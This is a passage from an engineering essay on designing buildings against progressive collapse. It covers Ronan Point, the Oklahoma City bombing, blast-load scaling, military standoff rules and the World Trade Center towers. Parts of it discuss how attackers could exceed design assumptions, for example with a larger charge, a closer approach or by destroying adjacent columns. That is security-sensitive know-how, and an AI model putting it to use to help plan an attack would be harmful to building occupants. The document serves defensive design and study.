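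Designers can tie the building together by running continuous steel through the joints between walls and floors. If a wall fails, the ties let the neighbouring walls hold up the floor like brackets, or let the floor hang from the panels above.

Engineers can also check for an alternate load path. They remove one load-bearing member on paper and calculate whether the rest of the structure would stand, using a lower factor of safety than usual. For a wall, the 1970 rule limited the length removed to 2.25 times the storey height. American agencies later wrote similar rules for the loss of a column.

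If removing a member would bring down too much of the building, the designer must make that member strong enough to withstand 34 kN/m² from any direction. Such a member is now called a key element.

The figure of 34 kN/m² is equivalent to 5 pounds per square inch. The Building Research Establishment described it as a practical target, chosen because no clear objective data existed. Webb traced it to a crack in a wall between two kitchens at Ronan Point and said that no great scientific study lay behind it. Existing blocks without gas had to withstand only half as much, about 17 kN/m². This was also a compromise, since it was roughly the upward pressure at which a ceiling slab in Ronan Point failed, and anything higher would have required new floors.

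A key element therefore has a margin of about 1.7 over the level that domestic gas explosions rarely exceed. Stronger explosions occur, and the theoretical maximum is twenty times the design figure, but the scientists considered it extremely impractical to build homes to withstand that.

The removal check needs no estimate of pressure, because it applies whether gas, a lorry or a bomb took the wall away. But it assumes that only one member is lost, and an attacker with enough explosive could choose to remove several. *The Relief of Gas and Vapour Explosions in Domestic Structures* reports that designers soon told the government's fire researchers they found it hard to allow for the loss of more than one outer wall in a flat, and asked when an explosion might remove several.

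Consultants reviewed the rule for the government around 1999 in DTLR's *Guidance on Robustness and Provision Against Accidental Actions*. They called its storey limit arbitrary but thought the rule had generally worked. Where problems arose, designers had usually ignored or misapplied it. The consultants estimated that the rule prevented one or two deaths a year, but this figure is very rough because data on collapses are sparse.

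The regulations now divide buildings into four classes, and designers must carry out a systematic risk assessment for those in the highest class, which includes stadiums (SteelConstruction.info, *Structural robustness*). But Arup's *Review of international research on structural robustness and disproportionate collapse* (2011) found that the guidance had changed little since Ronan Point, although floors now span much further and connections are lighter. Arup recommended reconsidering whether it is still enough for a building to survive the loss of one member. It also noted that the building regulations do not address malicious acts, although health and safety law requires designers to consider foreseeable attacks. The draft European standard that the earlier consultants used excluded sabotage and warfare.

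### The blocks still occupied

In September 2025, Apps and Brack reported that 740 large-panel high-rise blocks were still standing in England and 192 in Scotland. About 350 of the English blocks and 59 of the Scottish ones still had mains gas. No large-panel block in Britain has had a fatal collapse since 1968.

It is uncertain how many of them meet even the lower standard. In 1969 ministers refused to pay more than half the cost of strengthening, and many councils did nothing. In 2017 investigators found that four blocks on the Ledbury Estate in Southwark had a gas supply but could not withstand 17 kN/m², half of what the rules required of such blocks. A year later, surveys found two blocks at Broadwater Farm in Tottenham at risk of collapse from a gas explosion or a vehicle impact. Haringey Council emptied and demolished both.

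The Building Safety Regulator is reviewing the remaining blocks, and some owners may have to choose between expensive strengthening and demolition. Ilex House, a 17-storey tower in Islington, is one of the blocks with gas. The council says detailed surveys found it structurally sound, but in September 2025 the regulator had not yet decided whether to certify it.

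## The Oklahoma City bombing and design for the loss of a column

On 19 April 1995 a truck bomb exploded in front of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City. It killed 168 people and brought down nearly half of the nine-storey office block. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sent engineers to work out how the building had failed, and their report, FEMA 277 (1996), became the official account. As at Ronan Point, the spread of damage caused most of the collapse.

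NIST's *Oklahoma City Bombing 1995* reports that the designers had followed the codes of the early 1970s and that the investigating team thought the building very well detailed. But those codes did not require resistance to explosions or, in Oklahoma City, to earthquakes.

### Three columns and a girder

Columns on the street face stood 12.2 metres apart on the lowest two storeys and 6.1 metres apart above. A deep beam at third-floor level, called the transfer girder, carried the upper columns that had no column beneath them.

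The bomb, equivalent to about 1.8 tonnes of TNT, exploded a few metres from column G20. According to FEMA 277, as summarised by Hayes, Woodson and colleagues (2004) in *Earthquake Resistance and Blast Resistance*, the blast shattered G20. The next column on one side, G24, failed in shear, which means that one part of it slid past another. On the other side, G16 was on the point of failing in the same way.

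This left 48.8 metres between the girder's nearest remaining supports, four times the original span. Bending in a beam under an evenly spread load grows with the square of the span, so the girder faced roughly sixteen times its usual bending. The team concluded that even an undamaged girder could not have carried the load over that distance. Losing G20 alone would have doubled the span and quadrupled the bending, and NIST reports that it would also have overloaded the neighbouring columns. A factor of safety of 1.5 or 2 is far too small to cover either increase in bending.

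When the girder fell, the floors and columns above came down with it. The blast itself destroyed about 540 square metres of floor, or 4% of the building's total. It pushed the slabs upwards, and they had no steel near the top at mid-span to resist this. In all, 42% of the floor area was lost, about a tenth of it to the blast and the rest to the spread of the collapse. Corley and Sturm (2001), in *Forensic Engineering*, attribute up to 90% of the deaths to this spread.

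Some engineers who worked with the rescue crews interpreted the wreckage differently. Osteraas (2006), in *Murrah Building Bombing Revisited*, argues that the blast may have destroyed only one of the four columns lost. He suggests that the other three buckled because the blast had destroyed the beams and floors that braced them. Penn State's *Murrah Federal Building* notes that the rescue engineers watched the debris being removed, while FEMA's team arrived three weeks later. If Osteraas is right, stronger columns alone might not have saved the building, because they would still have needed floors to brace them.

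In *Murrah Building Collapse* (2011), Byfield and Paramasivam dispute the importance of the transfer girder. When they replaced it with ordinary beams and columns in their calculations, the extent of the collapse hardly changed. They blame the combination of a glass front and open-plan floors, and the lack of any alternate load path once several columns were lost.

### What earthquake detailing would have saved

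The FEMA team estimated that the detailing used in earthquake regions, meaning the arrangement of steel inside the concrete, would have reduced the collapsed area by 50% to 80%. The team had in mind a special moment frame, in which closely spaced steel hoops surround the columns and continuous bars run through the joints, so that the frame can bend a long way before it breaks.

Such a frame withstands the loss of a column better because its beams have steel along both the top and the bottom. The weight of a floor normally stretches the top of a beam where it passes over a column. If the column is lost, the beam sags there and stretches along the bottom, where an ordinary frame may have little steel. Designers in earthquake regions put steel on both faces because earthquakes bend beams in both directions. Corley and Sturm also thought that columns G16 and G24 would probably have survived with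 more hoops.

Hayes and colleagues, including two FEMA 277 authors, later tested the idea in more detail. They assumed the building stood in San Francisco and designed several ways to strengthen it against earthquakes, without considering explosions. They then calculated what the 1995 bomb would have done to each version. The costs in the table come from Lew's *Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building*, a NIST slide presentation.

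| Strengthening | Estimated cost | Floor area lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42% |
| Wide piers and deep beams on the street face | $2.37 million | 4% |
| Special moment frame on the street face | $3.64 million | 4% |
| Two walls deep inside the building | $1.95 million | 34% |
| The same walls, closer to the street | $2.30 million | 31% |

All the schemes addressed the same earthquake risk, but the interior walls did little against the bomb because they left the old street-face columns exposed. The piers cost about $0.4 million more than the cheapest scheme and reduced the loss from 34% to 4%. Strength added against earthquakes helped against the bomb only where it happened to reinforce the street face.

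The 4% is the floor area that the blast destroyed directly in 1995. The engineers assumed that these slabs would be lost again, and calculated that nothing else would fall. They relied partly on hand calculations and judgement, and considered only a single bomb of known size in a known position. The study is good evidence that this attack would have killed far fewer people in a tougher building, but it gives little evidence of how such a building would fare against an attacker who sees the new piers and brings a larger bomb.

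### Removing a column in the calculation

American rules adapted the British removal check of 1970. The engineer deletes a column from the model of the building and calculates whether the rest would stand.

Splitting the probability of collapse into three factors shows which part of the risk this check deals with:

P(collapse) = P(event) × P(local damage, given the event) × P(spread, given the damage)

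*Influence of Attacker's Prior Knowledge on the Performance of Redundant Systems* (Iannacone and Cao, 2025) sums this product over all the events and kinds of damage.

Suppose a building has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion each year, an explosion has a 1 in 10 chance of destroying a column, and the loss of a column has a 1 in 2 chance of causing a wider collapse. The risk of collapse is then 5 in a million a year. But once an attacker has destroyed a column, the chance of collapse is 1 in 2, regardless of the first two probabilities. The removal check covers only what happens after a column is lost, so engineers can use it without estimating how likely an attack is.

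The calculation has to allow for speed, because a bomb removes a column almost instantly. Treat the structure above the column as a spring with stiffness k, and let F be the load that the column carried. If the load passed to the spring slowly, the structure would sag by F/k. If the column vanishes at once, the load drops through a distance x and does work F·x, while the spring stores energy ½k·x². At the lowest point nothing is moving, so the two must be equal:

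F·x = ½k·x², and therefore x = 2F/k

The sag and the force in the spring, k·x = 2F, are both twice their static values. For example, a load of 100 tonnes on a structure with a stiffness of 10 tonnes per centimetre causes a sag of 10 centimetres if it is applied slowly. If the load is applied suddenly, the structure sags 20 centimetres and must briefly resist 200 tonnes before it rebounds and settles at 10 centimetres.

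The factor of 2 applies to an elastic structure, one that springs back fully. A ductile structure needs less strength, since it also absorbs energy by deforming permanently. Suppose that it starts to yield at a sag of y and then keeps resisting with a constant force R until it comes to rest at a sag of u. The load does work F·u, and the structure absorbs R·u − ½R·y. Setting these equal, and writing μ for the ratio u/y, gives

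R/F = μ / (μ − ½)

Engineers call μ the ductility demand. It measures how far the structure must stretch compared with the point at which it first yields.

| Strength divided by static load (R/F) | Ductility demand (μ) |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 (no permanent deformation) |
| 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 1.0 | No limit, so the structure falls |

The Society of American Military Engineers (SAME) gives the same values for ratios of 1.5 and 1.2, and considers the necessary detailing unlikely to be too expensive. A brittle structure, which breaks as soon as it reaches its limit, still needs the full factor of 2.

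Hayes and colleagues applied this to the strengthened Murrah Building. They counted the building's own weight plus a quarter of the usual live load, since offices are rarely full. They expected no further collapse if the remaining frame could carry more than twice this load, and failure if it could carry less than this load. For results in between, they examined whether the frame would bend or snap. In the final calculations, the frame could carry 2.3 times the load under both street-face schemes.

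### From federal guidelines to a national standard

The General Services Administration, which had commissioned the Murrah Building, had published guidelines for its own buildings by 2003. It told engineers to analyze a building with one column removed at a time, for example at a corner or in the middle of a side, and to double the load if they used a static calculation. The agency revised the guidelines in 2013 and 2016.

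The Department of Defense wrote its own rules, *UFC 4-023-03, Design of Buildings to Resist Progressive Collapse* (2005), to provide a uniform level of protection "without expensive or radical changes to typical design practice". The next edition, *UFC 4-023-03 Design of Buildings to Resist Progressive Collapse, with Change 4* (2009), applied to every building of three or more storeys, regardless of standoff, the distance kept between a possible bomb and the building. It was last amended in June 2024. According to SAME, it offered designers much the same three methods as the British rules: ties, alternate load paths and stronger individual members.

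The Department of Defense has archived UFC 4-023-03, though engineers still often cite it. The department's general rules for structural engineering, *UFC 3-301-01* (2023), have covered disproportionate collapse since an amendment of 14 January 2026, and were amended again on 30 January. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Clarification of Policies and Guidance Associated with Disproportionate Collapse* (2026), issued in February, refers to the 30 January version. A published copy of that version is now stamped "cancelled", so the department has probably replaced it again.

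The Army bulletin also refers to ASCE 76-23, *Standard for Mitigation of Disproportionate Collapse Potential in Buildings and Other Structures*, which took engineers ten years to write. NIST describes it as the first national building standard of its kind. It covers new and existing buildings and takes a performance-based approach, in which the engineer has to show how the building will behave instead of following prescribed rules.

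ENR's *Historic Standard Expected to End Debate on Disproportionate Collapse* reports that the standard was also meant to settle an argument over terms. A collapse is disproportionate if a major part of the structure falls from a comparatively small cause. A progressive collapse can be in proportion to its cause, for instance if a very large bomb destroys most of the columns and the damage then spreads a little further.

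### Attackers who can remove several columns

Designing a building to survive the loss of one column makes sense for accidents, because a lorry or a gas explosion will seldom destroy two, but an attacker can learn from the published rules which loss designers usually plan for. The Murrah Building lost three or four columns. In a row of evenly loaded beams, losing one column raises the bending fourfold and losing two adjacent columns raises it ninefold, so a building that barely survives the loss of one column may well collapse when it loses two.

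Stronger columns can limit this problem. In the calculation for the special moment frame, the bomb destroyed two neighbouring ground-floor columns, but the rest of the frame could carry the load. The original building lost its columns over a much longer stretch. A given bomb destroys fewer columns if each one is tougher, so an alternate load path and strong individual members together protect a building better than either does alone, although a large enough bomb would still defeat both.

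An attacker's knowledge of the structure also matters. Iannacone and Cao modelled ten parts that share a load equally. Five are brittle and lose all their strength when they fail, while the other five are ductile and keep carrying load after they yield. Their results imply that before the attack each part can carry, on average, twice its share of the load. The attacker destroys between one and four parts, either at random or with full knowledge of the system. The informed attacker always destroys ductile parts.

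Iannacone and Cao report the results as reliability indices. The table converts these indices into the chance that the whole system fails once the load has overcome at least one of the surviving parts. Without an attack, this chance is 0.5%.

| Parts destroyed | Random choice | Informed choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 4% |
| 2 | 13% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 86% |

Knowing a structure's design helps an attacker little if they can destroy only one part, but much more if they can destroy several. Being able to destroy one more part helps even more, since an informed attacker who destroys two parts succeeds less often than an uninformed one who destroys three. If real buildings behave like this, keeping drawings secret is useful, but making each column harder to destroy would protect a building more.

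The model probably understates what a well-informed attacker could do to a real building. It spreads the load of a lost part over all the remaining parts, whereas in a real building the neighbouring parts would take most of it, so an attacker could do more damage by choosing several columns next to each other. The model also treats all parts as equally easy to reach. Iannacone and Cao suggest that designers could use such calculations to choose between secrecy, stronger members and other measures, but they leave comparing these measures to later research.

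### When strong connections spread the damage

Uwe Starossek, a German structural engineer, objects to relying on continuity alone. Alternate load paths need strong connections, because the load that a lost column carried has to pass through them to the rest of the building. But if the rest of the building cannot carry that load, the same connections let the falling part pull down sections that would otherwise have stood. He therefore recommends dividing some structures into segments, so that a collapse stops at the boundary between them.

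The builders of the Murrah Building had cast the transfer girder in one piece with the floor. Rescue engineers found the girder in the debris, rotated 90 degrees. According to Penn State, they concluded that the sagging floor slabs had hung from it like cables and pulled it inwards. Osteraas recommended that designers consider structural "fuses", parts that give way early to protect more important ones.

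In *Arresting failure propagation in buildings through collapse isolation* (*Nature*, 2024), Nirvan Makoond and colleagues at the Technical University of Valencia describe testing a design based on this idea. They built a full-scale, two-storey concrete building with connections strong enough to redistribute the load after a small failure but weaker than the columns. In a larger failure, the connections would therefore break before the columns, and the falling part would separate from the rest.

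The researchers first removed two columns on either side of a corner column, and the whole building stood. When they then removed the corner column as well, that part of the building collapsed, but the connections broke as planned and the rest stayed up. In a computer simulation of the same building with the stronger connections that current guidelines recommend, the large failure brought down the whole building.

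An ordinary removal check gives no protection once an attacker destroys more than the designer assumed. Collapse isolation limits the damage in that case, but it does not protect the people in the part that falls, and an attacker with enough explosive could strike several parts. The test building was only two storeys high, so it is less certain that the boundaries would hold in a tall building, where far more debris would fall.

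The designer also has to keep the strength of the connections within a fairly narrow range. If they are too weak, the loss of a single column causes a partial collapse, but if they are too strong, the falling part pulls on the columns next to it until they fail too.

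## Designing a building for an assumed bomb

An engineer can check whether a building would survive the loss of a column without knowing what destroyed it. To design the column itself to survive a bomb, the engineer needs a blast load, but cannot estimate it from records as with a snow load. Instead, an authority specifies a charge weight, which is the mass of explosive expressed as an equivalent mass of TNT, and a standoff, which is the distance from the charge to the building. The engineer calculates the blast load from these.

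The calculation gives a peak pressure and an impulse, which is the pressure added up over the time it lasts. In one published example, 20 tonnes of stored explosive blow up 80 metres from a building. The peak pressure on the nearest columns is 350 kN/m², ten times the figure that British rules set for key elements after Ronan Point. The impulse is 6.2 kN·s/m². If the pressure falls steadily from its peak, it lasts only about 35 thousandths of a second, which is why a column can survive it.

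### Scaled distance

Engineers combine charge and standoff in a single number, the scaled distance:

Z = R / W^(1/3)

Here R is the distance in metres and W the charge weight in kilograms. The cube root appears because a blast that has travelled a distance R has spread its energy through a volume of air proportional to R³. The charge per unit volume is then proportional to W/R³, which equals 1/Z³. Two explosions in the open with the same scaled distance therefore produce about the same peak pressure, even if one charge is far larger.

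Keeping the scaled distance the same requires 2^(1/3) = 1.26 times the distance if the charge doubles, and 2.15 times the distance if the charge is ten times as large. A defender with enough land can therefore compensate for a much bigger bomb by moving the fence back. By the same rule, halving the distance reduces the scaled distance as much as making the charge eight times as large.

| Actual distance as a share of the planned standoff | Charge that would give the same peak pressure at the full standoff |
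|---|---|
| 94% | 1.2 times the assumed charge |
| 90% | 1.4 times |
| 75% | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 8 times |

The equivalence holds only for pressure. At a given scaled distance, the duration and the impulse grow with the cube root of the charge. Doubling the charge and moving it 26% further away leaves the peak pressure unchanged but raises the impulse by 26%. Halving the distance gives the same peak pressure as a charge eight times as large at the original distance, but half the impulse.

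The impulse often decides how much damage a wall suffers. Suppose that the blast ends before the wall has moved much. An impulse i on each square metre, which has mass m, sets the wall moving at a speed of i/m and gives it a kinetic energy of i²/(2m). The wall has to absorb this energy by bending. If it resists with a constant pressure r until it stops at a deflection u, it absorbs r·u, so

u = i² / (2·m·r)

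Doubling the impulse quadruples the deflection. Extra mass helps as much as extra strength, which is one reason engineers like concrete for this work.

The designer then has to decide how far the wall may bend. *Protective Construction Design Roadmap*, a guide by the US Navy engineer Luna, gives the usual American limit for protecting people as a rotation of two degrees at the supports. If a wall four metres high folds at mid-height, this limit lets the middle move about 7 centimetres. A wall bent that far is damaged but can usually bend somewhat further before it collapses.

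Ammunition depots apply the same cube-root rule to a known weight of explosive. In Luna's example, a site holds 50,000 pounds, and the rules require a distance in feet of 40 times the cube root of the weight in pounds, which is 1,474 feet (about 450 metres). Damage to an ordinary building at this distance would be about 5% of its replacement cost, though flying glass might still injure people inside. The depot can keep to 50,000 pounds by refusing further deliveries, but nobody can limit an attacker's stock this way.

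### The 20% allowance

The American manual for this kind of calculation is UFC 3-340-02, one of the Defense Department's Unified Facilities Criteria. According to WBDG's *UFC 3-340-02 Structures to Resist the Effects of Accidental Explosions*, it covers buildings where people make, test, store or dispose of explosives. Designers also use it to protect against attacks.

Ordinary building rules multiply the live load by 1.6 and reduce the calculated strength. UFC 3-340-02 sets both factors at 1.0 but still applies a factor of safety to the charge weight, which designers are to increase by 20%. Since the cube root of 1.2 is 1.063, this has the same effect on scaled distance as assuming the explosion is 6% closer.

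Deschambault and Zehrt, in *Comparison of US Blast Design Guidance Documents*, explain that the 20% allowance covers unexpected reflections of the shock wave, construction methods, the quality of materials and similar unknowns. These vary by chance, like the errors that a resistance factor covers in an ordinary beam. The 20% also seems to be a matter of judgment. Stewart (2019), in *Airblast Variability and Reliability-Based Design for Protective Structures*, sees little or no evidence to support it.

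An attacker can use up the allowance by bringing a fifth more explosive than the authority assumed. If the planned standoff is 25 metres, coming 1.5 metres closer has the same effect on the peak pressure. Either change leaves no margin for a bad joint or an unexpected reflection of the blast wave.

### Load factors for a given bomb

Blast loads vary even when the charge and distance are the same. Netherton and Stewart (2010), in *Blast Load Variability and Accuracy of Blast Load Prediction Models*, analysed field tests that should have given nearly identical results and found high variability in pressure, impulse and duration. They also measured the error of a widely used prediction formula.

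Estimates of the scatter differ a good deal. *Probabilistic analysis of near field blast loads* (Hu et al., 2024) cites 190 tests in which the standard deviation of the peak pressure was 23% of the mean, and other work that put it at 30% or more. Stewart uses about 9% for the error of the prediction formula, and thinks identical explosions differ hardly at all once instrument error is removed. Part of the difference between these estimates probably comes from pooling tests made under different conditions.

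Stewart turns the scatter into load factors by simulation. The simulation draws a charge, a distance and a prediction error at random, calculates the load, and repeats this many times. The load factor for 95% reliability is the load that 95% of the simulated loads stay below, divided by the load calculated without scatter.

For the 20-tonne store, Stewart assumes that the charge varies by only 2.5% and that the distance is known exactly. The factor for pressure is then 1.2 at 95% reliability and 1.25 at 99%. The traditional 20% allowance on the charge raises the pressure by about 17%, from 350 to 410 kN/m², which is close to the 95% factor. The allowance therefore looks about right for an accident at a well-run depot, provided that Stewart's estimate of the scatter is correct. If the standard deviation were 23%, as in the 190 tests, the factor at 95% would be about 1.4.

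A vehicle bomb is harder to predict. Stewart assumes that its charge has a standard deviation of 25% and its distance one of 5%, which gives these factors for the peak pressure:

| Scaled distance (m/kg^(1/3)) | 90% reliability | 95% reliability | 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.61 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.72 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.48 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.52 |

So for this kind of bomb, an allowance of 20% on the charge is too small even to cover chance variation.

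Other groups have derived factors of the same kind. *Reliability-based load factors for blast design* derives them from pressures recorded in field tests. Olmati, Vamvatsikos and Stewart (2017), in *Safety factor for structural elements subjected to impulsive blast loads*, offer a factor that lets a designer reach a chosen reliability with one structural analysis instead of many simulations. A complication is that a blast loads a building unevenly. Stewart, in *Spatial Variability of Explosive Blast Loading and its Effect on Disproportionate Collapse*, reports that pressures recorded by neighbouring gauges in the same explosion differ and are only moderately correlated. Two adjacent columns may therefore receive quite different loads.

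All this work applies probability only after someone has specified the threat. In Stewart's model of the vehicle bomb, the chance of a charge twice the expected size is about 1 in 600. That is reasonable if the attacker intends to bring the expected charge and makes a mistake. But the probability is close to 1 if the attacker has decided to bring twice as much, and the factors in the table then no longer provide the safety they appear to.

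In the 20-tonne example, the columns can lose their protection if the bomb is closer or larger than assumed. Stewart's designs allow only light damage under the assumed blast, which leaves a reserve before collapse. Without a load factor, a column collapses in about 1 in 800 explosions. The 20% allowance reduces this to about 1 in 20,000, and the factor for 99% reliability to about 1 in 70,000. But a column designed without a factor is almost certain to fail if the explosion happens at 60 metres instead of 80, or if the charge at 80 metres is two and a half times as large. The cube-root rule gives nearly the same equivalence between distance and charge, since (80/60)³ is about 2.4.

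### How an authority chooses the charge

The choice of charge and standoff therefore matters far more than the factor applied afterwards. Planners of American military buildings use the manual UFC 4-020-01, whose 2008 edition is still in the official list, WBDG's *About the UFC Program*. The Department of Defense's *DoD Minimum Antiterrorism Standards for Buildings* (UFC 4-010-01, 2018) describes how the two documents fit together. A team that includes intelligence, security and engineering staff estimates the likelihood of various attacks and the value of protecting the people and property in the building. From these estimates it derives a level of protection and a design basis threat, which is the attack that the building has to withstand.

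The four levels of protection set how much damage is acceptable. At the lowest, the structure is on the verge of collapse and most people in the damaged area suffer serious injuries, but the collapse is unlikely to spread. At the highest, the building can be used again immediately. Two buildings designed for the same bomb can therefore have very different margins against occupant deaths.

An attacker's intentions are hard to estimate, but a vehicle's size limits the explosive charge it can carry. A gate too low for lorries reduces the largest charge that could credibly be driven through it, and guards who search vehicles reduce it further. Under the Department of Defense's guidance, planners can use a controlled perimeter to limit the charge that can get close to a building. Buildings inside the fence then face, in effect, a bounded attacker, one whose resources have a credible upper limit.

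The building's safety then depends on the searches at the gate. Suppose planners expect these to limit any bomb that gets through to a tenth of the largest charge that could arrive outside. By the cube-root rule, they can place the building at 46% of the distance they would otherwise need. If the guards miss a fully loaded vehicle, the building faces ten times its assumed charge, and a 20% allowance would be almost useless.

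Planners must also decide what kind of attacker to expect. The guidance accepts kerbs or landscaping to keep vehicles at a distance if the attacker wants to avoid notice, but calls for barriers that can stop a moving vehicle if the attacker is willing to die. A vehicle's energy rises with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy a barrier must absorb to a quarter. The guidance therefore also recommends avoiding long, straight approaches.

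Once the team has chosen a charge, the designer can compensate for a shorter distance with a stronger building, or the reverse. For each common type of wall, the department's tables give a distance at which ordinary construction is enough. If the building is closer than that, an engineer has to analyse the blast and strengthen the building. For new buildings, the guidance advises against going below a scaled distance of 3 in feet and pounds, or about 1.2 in metres and kilograms, however strong the walls are. For a bomb like the one at the Murrah Building, this minimum is about 14.5 metres.

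### What American rules now require

The minimum standoff for most military buildings is no longer based on an assumed bomb. Earlier editions of UFC 4-010-01 set distances to car parks, roads and perimeters, which varied with the building's construction and occupancy. Gardner and Quiel (2013), in *Updated Military Criteria for Antiterrorism Design*, considered new standoffs for conventional construction the most obvious change in the 2012 edition. According to a briefing by NAVFAC (2024), the Navy's engineering command, the 2018 edition dropped the assumed bomb and most of the distances on instructions that came partly from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. An Army bulletin, *Revisions to Antiterrorism Criteria for Buildings* (2019), forecast significant savings and announced the withdrawal of a separate, restricted document that had listed the distances.

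The current version, amended in May 2024, applies to most buildings where at least 11 Defense Department personnel routinely work or live. A new building inside a base must have 50 feet (15 metres) of clear space and standoff between it and whatever lies beyond the fence. This distance includes both sides of the perimeter, and at least 20 feet of it must be on the inside. The clear zones exist mainly so that guards can see who is approaching. Existing buildings inside a perimeter are exempt from this rule, and cars may park close to the walls.

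The other requirements are cheap measures that help against bombs of many sizes. Windows must have laminated glass or polycarbonate, which should produce fewer dangerous fragments but need not resist the blast. Outer doors must open outwards, so that a blast pushes them into their frames instead of into the room. New masonry walls need steel reinforcement.

The Department of Defense says it takes this approach because protecting every building against the worst case would be too expensive, and it considers the location and severity of attacks unpredictable. The minimum rules are meant to protect people from an explosion aimed at another building nearby. A building that is itself a likely target, or that stands outside a base, needs its own assessment under UFC 4-020-01. The scaled-distance minimum and the tables of distances apply only after such an assessment or on instructions from a commander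 or agency.

Offices that the department leases away from its own land follow the standard of the Interagency Security Committee, which President Clinton created after the Oklahoma City bombing to set security rules for civilian federal buildings. The standard rates each building on a five-level scale, using factors such as size, population and symbolic importance, and ties security measures to the rating. It too does not assume the same bomb for every building. In 1999 Congress set a stricter rule for embassies, requiring new American diplomatic buildings to stand at least 100 feet (30 metres) from their perimeters unless the requirement was waived.

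### Attackers who go elsewhere

UFC 4-010-01 exempts family housing with 12 units or fewer per building, partly because terrorists have rarely attacked such housing directly. Relying on this record is sensible as long as attackers keep their habits, but it will be a poor guide if they respond to stronger offices by attacking homes. Similarly, when one defender strengthens a building and its neighbours do not, attackers may bomb somewhere else instead.

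The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler looked for this effect in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993). They analyzed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 using a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which the number of attacks of each kind depends on the earlier numbers of every kind. Such a model can show whether one kind of attack rises as another falls. After the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them became less frequent, but assassinations increased. Airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased other kinds of hostage-taking.

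These counts are fairly good evidence that attackers substitute one target for another, but they cannot show that the same groups switched, because the groups and the governments that supported them also changed in those years, among other things. Fortification can still save lives despite substitution, because the new attacks may be fewer or less deadly. Suppose that strengthening an embassy deters ten attacks that would each have killed five people there. If six of them happen elsewhere and kill four people each, 24 people die instead of 50. But if the six attacks hit crowded places and kill ten people each, 60 people elsewhere die instead of 50 at the embassy.

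The Istanbul bombings of November 2003 are the usual example of attackers passing over a fortified building for less protected targets. Lorry bombs struck two synagogues on 15 November, then the British consulate and HSBC's Turkish headquarters on 20 November, killing about 60 people. Earlier that year, the American consulate had moved from the city centre to a fortified hilltop site. A captured suspect reportedly said that the group had considered attacking it but found the security too tight.

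It is less clear that the bombers chose the targets they hit because of the new consulate. The main evidence is what suspects said in custody. The synagogues and the British consulate were attractive targets in their own right. Britain had joined the invasion of Iraq that spring, and the second pair of bombs exploded while President Bush was on a state visit to London. The plotters may have wanted to attack the British whatever the Americans built. If the suspect's account is true, the hilltop site probably saved lives at the American consulate, but it did not protect anyone in the older and more exposed buildings downtown.

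## The World Trade Center towers and loads outside the design basis

The twin towers of the World Trade Center in New York, each 110 storeys high, were completed in 1972 and 1973. Their engineers had designed them for gravity, wind and, unusually, the accidental impact of an airliner. On 11 September 2001 hijackers flew a Boeing 767 into each tower. Both withstood the impact but fell within two hours, after fires that the designers had apparently not considered.

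### Wind, gravity and a Boeing 707

Each tower was a steel tube of closely spaced columns around a core of heavier ones. The need to resist wind determined how strong the outer columns were. NIST, which investigated the collapses, found that the design wind loads were significantly higher than the New York City code required. How much reserve strength the towers had against wind is less clear, because two consultants' 2002 estimates of the wind loads differed by up to 40%.

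In light wind, most of this strength was available to carry weight. *The Total Collapse of the Twin Towers* (Lalkovski and Starossek, 2022) cites FEMA's calculation that the outer columns at the 80th floor of the South Tower were using less than 20% of their strength and the core columns about 60%. These figures give factors of safety of more than 5 and about 1.7. The outer columns carried 40% of the weight and the core columns 60%, so together they could have carried about three times the weight above them.

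Accounts differ on what kind of aircraft impact the designers considered. Leslie Robertson, who directed the structural design, recalled considering a Boeing 707 flying slowly, most likely lost in dense fog. "We didn't have suicidal terrorists in mind," he said, according to the New York Academy of Sciences' *The Structural Design of the Twin Towers*. His firm's statement, LERA's *World Trade Center*, also describes an accidental impact by a 707 trying to land. But NIST found Port Authority documents indicating that in February and March 1964 engineers had analysed the impact of a 707 flying at 600 mph.

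A plausible landing-approach speed for the lost aircraft is 180 mph. At 600 mph, the same aircraft would have (600/180)², or about 11, times the kinetic energy. *Baseline Structural Performance and Aircraft Impact Damage Analysis* (Sadek, Simiu and colleagues, 2004) gives a speed of 443 mph for the aircraft that hit the North Tower. For aircraft of equal weight, that is six times the energy of a 707 at 180 mph and 55% of the energy of one at 600 mph. Robertson put the actual energy at three to six times what he had considered, which fits a design speed of roughly 180 to 260 mph.

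Whether the attack exceeded the design impact therefore depends on which account is right, and the surviving records do not show which one is. NIST's *FAQs* (2011) explain that investigators found no documentation of the method or criteria used in the 707 analysis. The investigators could not verify the Port Authority's claim that such an impact would cause only local damage, and engineers in the 1960s had very limited means of calculating the damage.

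The evidence about fire is clearer. NIST reported in a 2005 briefing that the 1964 analysis had not considered the effect of the fires after the impact. Bažant and Zhou suggest in *Why Did the World Trade Center Collapse?* (2001) that an earlier accident may have given engineers false confidence. In 1945, a B-25 bomber flew into the Empire State Building at about 250 mph. According to Discover's *What We Learned About Tall Buildings from the World Trade Center Collapse*, the steel columns suffered no significant damage, the fire stayed essentially on two floors, and firemen put it out in 40 minutes.

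### How the towers stood and then fell

The first aircraft hit the North Tower at 8.46 am, and the tower fell 102 minutes later, at 10.28. The second hit the South Tower at 9.02, and that tower fell 56 minutes later, at 9.58.

The impacts hardly moved the towers as a whole. Bažant and Zhou estimated the movement from conservation of momentum. If an aircraft of 179 tonnes flying at 550 km/h shares its momentum with the equivalent of 141,000 tonnes of building, the tower moves at only 0.19 metres per second. With a sway period of 14 seconds, it would bend by at most 0.19 × 14/2π, or about 0.4 metres, at the level of the impact, which Bažant and Zhou considered well within the range that the designers had allowed for wind. At 443 mph, it would bend by nearly 0.6 metres.

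The local damage was severe. Bažant and Verdure (2006), in *Mechanics of Progressive Collapse*, put the loss at about 60% of the columns on the face the aircraft hit, or 13% of all the columns at that level. NIST concluded that the towers remained standing because the load moved to other columns. The hat truss, a frame at the top of each tower intended to support a television antenna, also kept the damaged core from collapsing sooner.

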